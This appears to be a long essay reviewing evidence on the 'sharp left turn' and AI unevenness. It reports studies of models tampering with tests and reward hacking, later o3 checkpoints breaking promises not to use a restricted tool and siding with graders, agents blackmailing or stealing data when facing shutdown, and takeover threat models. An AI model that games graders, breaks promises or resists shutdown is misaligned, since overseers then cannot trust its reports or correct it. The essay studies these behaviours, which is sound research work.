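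Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in November 2025 under conditions closer to a lab's ordinary training. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. They fine-tuned a model on made-up documents about such tricks and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model's behavior got worse on all six of their alignment tests at about the time it began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning even on cheating that did only minor harm greatly increased successful cheating on other tasks.

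Skills rarely spread this far. Training on mathematics did little or nothing for law and medicine, while training on insecure code changed a model's answers about medicine, money and history. One likely reason is that the model trained on insecure code had nothing new to learn. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a model that has only learned to predict text can imitate almost any author. Developers then train it to play one character, usually a friendly assistant, but it can fall out of character. In February 2024, users found a question that made Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. Fine-tuning on insecure code may make a model more likely to play a malicious character, and such a character behaves badly on every subject.

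Evans's work on *persona vectors* supports this explanation. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans, traits such as maliciousness have representations inside a model. Researchers can find a trait's representation by comparing examples with and without the trait, and can then strengthen or weaken the trait.

The broad spread of bad behavior may be good news. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky and others thought so, because they had feared that training would produce good behavior only in small areas of an otherwise misaligned model. If a model has already learned a concept of goodness from its training text, a few good examples might be enough to make it behave well in other areas too.

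OpenAI tested how broadly good behavior generalizes in June 2026 by adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating and deception elsewhere, and harmful fine-tuning did less damage to the new model than to the old one. Most experiments on skills have found much narrower transfer.

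Another experiment bears on Yudkowsky's argument that training can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions. Chloe Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain opinions about cheese, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie, by pro-American values. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same opinions by affordability, then fine-tuned both copies on those opinions. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the first copy later favored pro-American policies, while the second preferred accessible art and fashion. The examples alone did not determine which goal the model learned, which fits Yudkowsky's argument, but the researchers could influence the goal by first giving the model a reason for the opinions.

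The same method cut the share of harmful responses by one open model, Qwen3-32B, from 54% to 7% in simulated offices where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to blackmail someone or steal data. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether the improvement persists through reinforcement learning.

When behavior spreads easily across tasks, bad behavior can spread too, so a lab that accidentally rewards cheating in a few faulty tasks may change how its model acts in tasks the lab never examined. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will act as it did before in situations their latest training didn't cover, because its behavior there may have improved or worsened.

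The spread also has limits. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including many that a model could pass only by cheating. Astral Codex Ten describes the result, nicknamed Hacker Opus, as an enthusiastic cheat on graded tasks. But it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot and when someone urged it to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only when the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader clearly visible.

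This looks like a jagged profile of behavior, with a boundary between good conduct and bad. It also conflicts with Anthropic's 2025 result, in which learning to cheat made a model behave worse on every test. The two experiments used different models and training, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Nobody can yet predict from a training set how widely it will affect behavior.

### How often models cheat

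Models from different companies cheat at very different rates. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported the results. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

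The seven models that cheated least here all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. We wouldn't expect this if alignment simply got worse as ability rose, because the strongest models would then cheat most. Training choices seem to matter more than ability at this level, which is encouraging because developers can change them.

Even the lowest rate adds up over a working day. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. Gray Swan makes the same point in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

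The figures depend heavily on the test. In CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The second-lowest rate was Muse Spark 1.3's 39%, so any OpenAI model on that list cheated at least 39% of the time. Yet OpenAI took the first four places in Gray Swan's tracker. GPT-6.2 Astra came out between the two tests' releases, and OpenAI may have fixed a lot in that time, but the scenarios also differed. An older set of tests, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% to only 13.9% across 13 models.

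Good conduct on one kind of test doesn't guarantee it on another. Gray Swan also measured how often an attacker could hijack a model by hiding instructions in material it was reading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. A different Google model had the worst cheating record in the tracker.

Poor understanding doesn't explain most of the cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, often presenting the trick as legitimate problem-solving. MIRI adds that agents sometimes break an instruction not to cheat while mentioning it in their reasoning. Millidge may well be right that models learn human values easily, but they can still break rules that they cite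 correctly.

### Does more training teach models to please the grader?

A model could cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping a difficult test, without reasoning about its grader. It would be more worrying if the model had learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. In one test, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

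Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, set out to measure this tendency. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because a capable model may recognize the setup as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and sided with the user. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

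1. They had a language model write thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far behavior followed the grader's supposed preference.

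The method needs a conflict between what the grader wants and what leadership wants, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt it after guessing that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

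They then applied it to versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. On trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. In conflicts such as those between users and the leadership, the models' behavior changed much less over the run.

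Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, which it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The earlier version's rate of broken promises varied by 16 percentage points depending on what it believed about the grader, and the later version's varied by 78. The later version could keep a promise, and usually did when it expected a reward for honesty. In that case it broke 9% of its promises, compared with 24% for the earlier version, so a lab that tested only that case would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

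Training that directly rewards cheating has a similar effect. The same team's *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* describes an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its tendency to follow the grader on one style of code rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model, which had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, changed much less.

OpenAI had not yet given the tested versions of o3 any safety training, so these results don't describe the model that people used. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3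 result.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. With only one environment, the odds of a trick that works there and of a general habit of pleasing the grader both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. With ten environments and 100 rounds in each, the odds of a trick that works in only one environment grow just 2.7-fold, while those of the general habit still grow 21,000-fold, so the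 habit overtakes the tricks even if it started out a thousand times rarer. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which reward-seeking dominates if the environments are varied enough, however rare it was at the start.

If this prediction is right, the thousands of environments that Patel expects automated engineers to build might fill the gaps in a model's skills but also strengthen its reward-seeking. Varied training may pull an AI's goals toward whatever the grader rewards, whereas in Yudkowsky's account nothing pulls them in any direction. But doing what the developers intend is also useful in every environment, so reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where graders make mistakes. Graders make more mistakes on open-ended work, where labs most need to improve their models.

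### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he made the point, complains that people worried about AI treat each disturbing incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. He thinks good behavior has so far carried over fairly well to situations somewhat unlike those in training. When models do misbehave, it is mostly for recognizable ends, such as finishing the task, rather than for strange goals of their own.

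The evidence from current models doesn't support a general rule that ability generalizes further than alignment. The effects of OpenAI's training on good traits generalized more widely than those of most training in mathematics. But the experiments with o3 and Hacker Opus show that some of this good behavior may depend on what a model believes about its grader. That dependence matters more as supervision gets weaker.

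Højmark and colleagues point out that an AI might please its graders only to avoid being modified, or to gain influence later. Such an AI would have no reason to keep pleasing them once they could no longer affect what it cares about. Until then it would pass tests of alignment, and further training against bad behavior might teach it only which behavior passes those tests. To detect this motive, researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings or change its beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did.

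Even those methods can only study existing models. In a comment on his own essay, Byrnes writes that observing today's models can't settle the dispute, because they don't yet make discoveries on their own without limit. No experiment described here had a model do this.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that an AI doesn't need perfect values to be safe, so long as it reliably refuses to deceive people or seize power. He compares this to image-recognition software, which works quite differently from human vision but well enough to be useful, including on new kinds of pictures. But unlike image software, which doesn't choose what it looks at, an AI that invents new technology also creates new opportunities to misuse it. Carlsmith himself would consider it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down such opportunities if their motives are strange.

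## Does unevenness now count against a turn that has not yet come?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that current models are uneven. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of shallowness in that year's models. A Claude model got stuck in loops while playing Pokémon, and models misread clocks and fell for altered versions of the surgeon riddle. Another example is KataGo, a program that was among the best Go players in the world in late 2022. Researchers found a predictable series of moves that made it blunder in ways an amateur wouldn't, and two years later engineers still couldn't protect it against such attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the field is making progress and that it isn't clear how long the shallowness will last.

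This reply is consistent with the original claim, which didn't specify when the turn would come. An uneven model may not have reached it yet. But the examples now fit poorly with the view that shallowness is a single condition. If it were, one fix should have removed the weaknesses at Pokémon and at reading clocks at about the same time. A Google model finished a Pokémon game in May 2025, while the best model still misread a third of ClockBench's clocks in September 2026. KataGo is a better example, because it shows that a program can play far above the human level for years and still lack a piece of understanding that amateurs have.

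### Smooth progress and sudden results

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) that steady progress can still end in a sudden change, which they call a threshold effect. Their example is nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to 0.98 new ones on average, it has died out after 500 rounds. If each leads to 1.02, there are about 20 million neutrons after the same number of rounds. A little more uranium is enough to raise the average from 0.98 to 1.02, and nothing unusual happens to any single neutron. So the consequences of AI progress could be sudden even though METR's curve of time horizons is smooth.

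As evidence that intelligence has such a threshold, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, with no special module for engineering. They admit they don't know which change mattered. It could have been communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture in which every ingredient had to be good enough. AI may not repeat the steps humans took, since language models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. They suggest AI might be missing long-term memory and continual learning (learning that continues after training ends), and that something may "click" once someone fixes these.

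They also suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, though it might instead take a new design and a decade of research. The idea that size alone might be enough has already had some tests. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate that they cite. That 1,200-fold increase equals about five successive fourfold increases. Models became far more useful over this range, but none has yet pulled away from the rest as humans did from other animals.

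Yudkowsky and Soares then write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their wider case. Their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. A possible threshold mainly affects how soon people need to act. As they put it, hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way. Anyone who waits until AI beats people at every mental task may have very little time left.

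*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats unevenness in much the same way in "Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?" If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, neither is clearly smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it would be silly to call them equals. An AI could therefore keep some odd weaknesses and still surpass people at the skills that matter most.

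Evidence of uneven abilities can hardly weaken this wider case, but the wider case leaves out most of what distinguishes the sharp left turn. If labs trained an AI in two thousand skills one at a time over 20 years, the claims that abilities generalize broadly and arrive suddenly would both be false, but the wider case would still hold if the AI had the wrong goals.

### One weak skill among ten

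An uneven AI could be close to a large gain. Suppose a job requires ten skills and fails if any one of them fails. An AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the skills and 20% of the time at the tenth, so its chance of completing the job is 0.99⁹ × 0.20, or 18%. If the tenth skill also rises to 99%, the chance becomes 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Someone who had looked only at how often the AI completed the job would not have guessed that improving one skill would make it usually succeed.

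However, this calculation doesn't make the gain sudden. If the tenth skill improves over several years from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, the success rate passes through 37%, 55% and 73% on its way to 90%. The success rate rises only as abruptly as the weak skill improves, unless the job requires that skill many times in a row. The example does explain why the gain could be broad, since a thousand different jobs held back by the same weak skill would all become possible together.

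The number of gaps also matters. The table compares this AI with one that has seven skills at 0.99 and three at 0.60. Both start out about equally good at the job.

| Gaps closed | One skill at 0.20 | Three skills at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 20% |
| One | 90% | 33% |
| Two | | 55% |
| Three | | 90% |

The second AI improves in three steps, and people can observe each step before the next. If different jobs depend on different weak skills, the gains spread out further, because each repair helps with only some of the jobs. Current models look more like the second AI. They have trouble with dexterity, judging research proposals and working out what a user wants, and no obvious single change would fix all three. The gaps that have closed so far also closed at different times.

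The best candidate for one dominant gap is the inability to learn on the job, which would hurt an AI in almost any long-running work. Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay from March 2026, Byrnes doubts that the usual workaround, having models write notes for themselves, can fill this gap. A model can leave itself a note about where to look the next time it meets a certain bug. But Byrnes thinks that real understanding has to be in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can't come from text in front of it. For example, he thinks no set of notes could realistically give a working grasp of linear algebra to a model whose training data contained none.

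If Byrnes is right, someone might close this gap suddenly by inventing a new training method. But if notes and longer context work well enough, the gap is already closing gradually. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but improved little in medicine, which suggests that learning within a single session, at least, was not the last ability that models lacked.

People can do the tasks that an AI does badly. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) multiplies success rates in the same way but assigns each task to the AI or to a person, whichever is better at it. If a person does the tenth task with 95% success, the person and the AI together already complete 87% of jobs, and fixing the AI's weakness adds only about four points. Employers would barely notice the improvement, but it would matter far more for control of the AI, because the AI could then do the whole job without anyone's cooperation.

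Coey also warns against judging an AI by its worst skill. If an AI's skills are very uneven, the others will be far above human level by the time the worst one reaches it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice not to wait until AI is better than humans at everything, but it doesn't imply that the last weakness will disappear abruptly.

### What made humans different?

The belief in a threshold rests heavily on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope offers another explanation for the difference between the two species. He starts by noting that natural selection changes a species' genes slightly in each generation, while an animal's brain learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates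 for every step that evolution takes. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies.

Human culture allowed people to pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives. On this account, brains improved smoothly, but the results changed suddenly because humans stopped losing almost everything they learned. Pope sees no similar store of wasted learning in AI development, where labs put most of their computing power into one large training run. Labs train each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even reusing that work perfectly would make little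 difference.

Pope compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about car safety from a company run by insane space clowns. The company's cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, which other carmakers don't do.

Pope also rejects using evolution as evidence about goals. In answer to Soares's point about contraception, he argues that each person's brain learns its values afresh from the world it grows up in, so the ancestral and modern cases are two separate training runs. Comparing them doesn't show how a single trained system behaves when its situation changes.

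Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AIs improve AI research or because they collect new training data. He expects such a takeoff to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance. He also expects the gains to be less general, because humans became good at many things by learning from many fields, and an AI would likewise struggle to become competent in a new field without data from it. The weak transfer from mathematics to law and medicine fits this prediction well. The mathematical results fit it less well, since models went far beyond what any mathematician had written down, though they could check their proofs.

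Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. But in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he objects that Pope explains how people produce ideas and pass them on, but not how they select and accumulate them. Language models already do the first two about as well as people. On Byrnes's account, an AI that could also select and accumulate ideas would go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge. He adds that the human jump continued after culture began. If his fictional designer Ev came back after another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised by what people were doing.

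Byrnes is especially critical of the idea that new data limits how far an AI can get. He compares experiments to fuel, and a researcher's judgment to the engine and steering wheel. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds that the data he needs is already in published papers that nobody has analyzed well. An AI with excellent judgment might therefore learn a great deal before it needed a new laboratory.

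Byrnes is fairly close to Pope on speed, though. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time. He defends the claims about breadth and alignment much more than the claim about suddenness. His answer also depends on AI being able to judge ideas without a program to check them, an ability that current models have not clearly shown.

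Pope's mechanism may have a counterpart in AI after all. Copies of a model work through enormous numbers of conversations and tasks, and most of what each copy learns is lost when its session ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If labs found a way to combine what all the copies learn, AI might gain a store of learning like the one humans gained through culture. Labs can already train new models on records of old sessions, so they probably use some of this learning already, but nobody has measured how much remains unused.

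Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, put a more general argument to Pope in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* in October 2023. He imagined surveying the Earth a million years ago, seeing fish that swam and beavers that built dams, and finding no sign that one species would soon go to the Moon. This is a fair warning against assuming that specialized abilities must stay specialized. But the same argument could be made whatever the fish and beavers were doing, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a turn is.

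### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI don't expect language models to cause it. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that language models would become useful tools but never general intelligences. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of that.

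Ruthenis thinks people misunderstand how models are uneven. Being good at physics and bad at history would be a normal sort of unevenness. But a model may succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one that anyone who could do the first could also do. Ruthenis therefore pictures a model's competence as scattered points in the space of all problems, each a problem whose solution was in the training data, with a small neighborhood around it.

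The mathematics of 2026 is hard to reconcile with this picture. No model's training data included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and if such a proof counts as being in the neighborhood of something that was included, the neighborhoods are enormous. Ruthenis had doubted that longer reasoning would lead to AI solving mathematics, but he wrote in *A Bear Case* that if this happened, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

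Whether AI has solved mathematics depends on the definition. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that before the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Noam Brown said "We still haven't solved math," because GPT-6 Astra wasn't building new branches of the subject. Ruthenis's follow-up essay, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, uses a narrower definition, under which a model has solved math if, in hours, it can do as much work toward proving or disproving a precisely stated theorem as a mathematician does in a decade. The best models already do this for many problems.

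The follow-up also argues that an AI could reach this level without general intelligence. A model can work with much more information at once than a person can and draw on far more theorems, so it can often find an obscure existing tool where a person would have to invent something. The unit distance disproof fits this description fairly well.

Ruthenis described four possible futures for language models. He gave an 80% chance that they will never become general or automate AI research, and a 5% chance that they are already generally intelligent. He gave a 10% chance to an "awakening," in which a model suddenly stops making the strange mistakes that every earlier model made. This is very close to a sharp left turn, and Ruthenis expected alignment tools to fail when it happened. In the last scenario, which he also put at 5%, language models automate research on language models but never have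 this awakening. They might do in minutes some tasks that would take a person a thousand years, and still fail to subtract 9.11 from 9.9.

The 80% estimate relied on the judgment that no model had yet done anything innovative, which was no longer true by mid-2026. It isn't obvious which of the other scenarios should gain the most probability. The last one best matches a model that proves famous theorems, does a growing share of AI research and still makes strange mistakes, but Ruthenis had considered that scenario one of the least likely.

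Byrnes also expects the main danger to come from a different kind of AI. In early 2026 he told Shapira, in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, that he believed the impressive reports about coding agents. But he studies AI that works more like a brain, which could start companies and invent science and technology from scratch. He expects this branch of AI to grow and fears the result.

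If the sharp left turn concerns some other kind of system, the unevenness of language models is little evidence against it. But experiments on language models, including those that found reward-seeking, would then also be weaker evidence for it. The prediction would rest mostly on the human case and on the belief that a more general method exists and that someone will find it. Soares's original essay doesn't specify how the AI would work, so the claim could be about another kind of system but doesn't have to be.

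### How far should the odds move?

Unevenness can count strongly against one version of the turn and barely at all against another. Bayes' rule makes this precise. To update on a piece of evidence, multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then divide each product by the total. The three hypotheses and all the inputs below are illustrative:

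- **Early generality:** varied training produces a general core early, so by now models should be good at most things at about the same time.
- **Late threshold:** the core appears only beyond a point that no model has reached.
- **Gradual progress:** there is no such point, and abilities improve domain by domain.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of today's unevenness | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
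| Early generality | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Late threshold | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Gradual progress | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Early generality loses almost three-quarters of its probability. The late threshold gains a little, because it predicted unevenness nearly as well as gradual progress did. Together, the two versions of the turn fall from 50% to 38%, so someone who started with these numbers should be only somewhat less confident in the turn.

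The result is most sensitive to the figure of 0.8. Unevenness alone is unsurprising before a threshold, but someone who believed that serious research requires a general core would not have expected an AI without one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If that lowers the figure to 0.4, the probability of a late threshold falls to 20% and that of gradual progress rises to 74%. People who hold this belief can avoid the reduction by saying that mathematics never needed the core, but then they need to explain which abilities do.

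The priors also have to be the probabilities that a person would have given before seeing the models. Someone who believed in early generality in 2022 and moved to a late threshold after seeing the models' uneven results can't go back and give the late threshold a high prior.

Years without a turn are also only weak evidence against one. Suppose the late threshold has a posterior of 33% and, if it exists, is equally likely to be reached in any of the next ten years. One uneventful year would lower its probability only to about 31%, and five would lower it to about 20%. If people who expect the threshold give no range of dates, uneventful years need not lower its probability at all.

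### What people said in advance

Soares anticipated the complaint that nothing could prove him wrong. In a note to his 2022 essay, he said in advance that he would not count language models learning to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions as evidence that alignment is easy. He compares this to chimpanzees, which follow human cues more readily than squirrels do. That doesn't mean a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more willing to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes.

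He also says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind if it undermined his model. So could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admits that skeptics are likely to remain skeptical until it is too late, because people have already seen most of the evidence that he expects to give advance warning.

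So the claim is falsifiable, but evidence from before the turn can test it only weakly. Many people in 2022 might have accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as one of Soares's thresholds. Since he didn't list any, nobody can now say whether AI has passed one.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed a more specific test. Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In his view, an AI that books travel must learn from mistakes made in real organizations, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Cotra asked what would happen if skills from games, code and simulations carried over to messy real tasks. Narayanan agreed that substantial generalization from games to open-ended tasks would count heavily against the speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations.

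The same test bears on the sharp left turn because it measures whether AI gets good at things it has not practiced. But Cotra pointed out that the test is hard to carry out. Researchers can't tell whether a skill has transferred unless they know what the model trained on, and labs don't tell them. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell how much of AI's progress on freelance projects came from transfer. In small experiments where researchers know what the models trained on, practice on games has somewhat improved written reasoning but has not clearly improved repairs of real software.

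Cotra imagined a small team building an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell because it checked everything three times. Narayanan said this would be very convincing, since cost barriers don't last long. In 2025 he saw no sign that more computing power alone could achieve that reliability.

Cotra also proposed looking inside the AI companies. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if their staff began letting AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large amounts of money. OpenAI's own use of AI fell well short of this in the figures it published in September 2026, because its agents rarely did high-level planning.

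Narayanan thinks that people who call for costly precautions should tie their warnings to something observers can track continuously. Otherwise, he argues, their case has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. His objection applies especially to the late threshold if nobody can say what leads up to it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that not knowing where the threshold lies is a reason for more caution. That may be good advice, but not knowing where the threshold lies doesn't make it more likely to exist.

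The leading proponents have not changed their conclusion. Soares said in *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI* (The American Conservative) that the top companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at all mental tasks. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organization Resolution. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI was probably beyond current human institutions, and Irving signaled strong disagreement. Evidence of uneven abilities can't settle that dispute, which is about how hard alignment is.

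Others now expect very powerful AI soon without relying on a mysterious last piece. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano, who has not shared the belief in a sharp discontinuity, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He also argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Cotra raised a similar concern in 2025, that companies would build a flexible, general system almost entirely from simulations and internal use. Christiano thinks an AI like the one he describes would not need every human skill, so it might be dangerous while still failing at many of the tasks that make current models look uneven.
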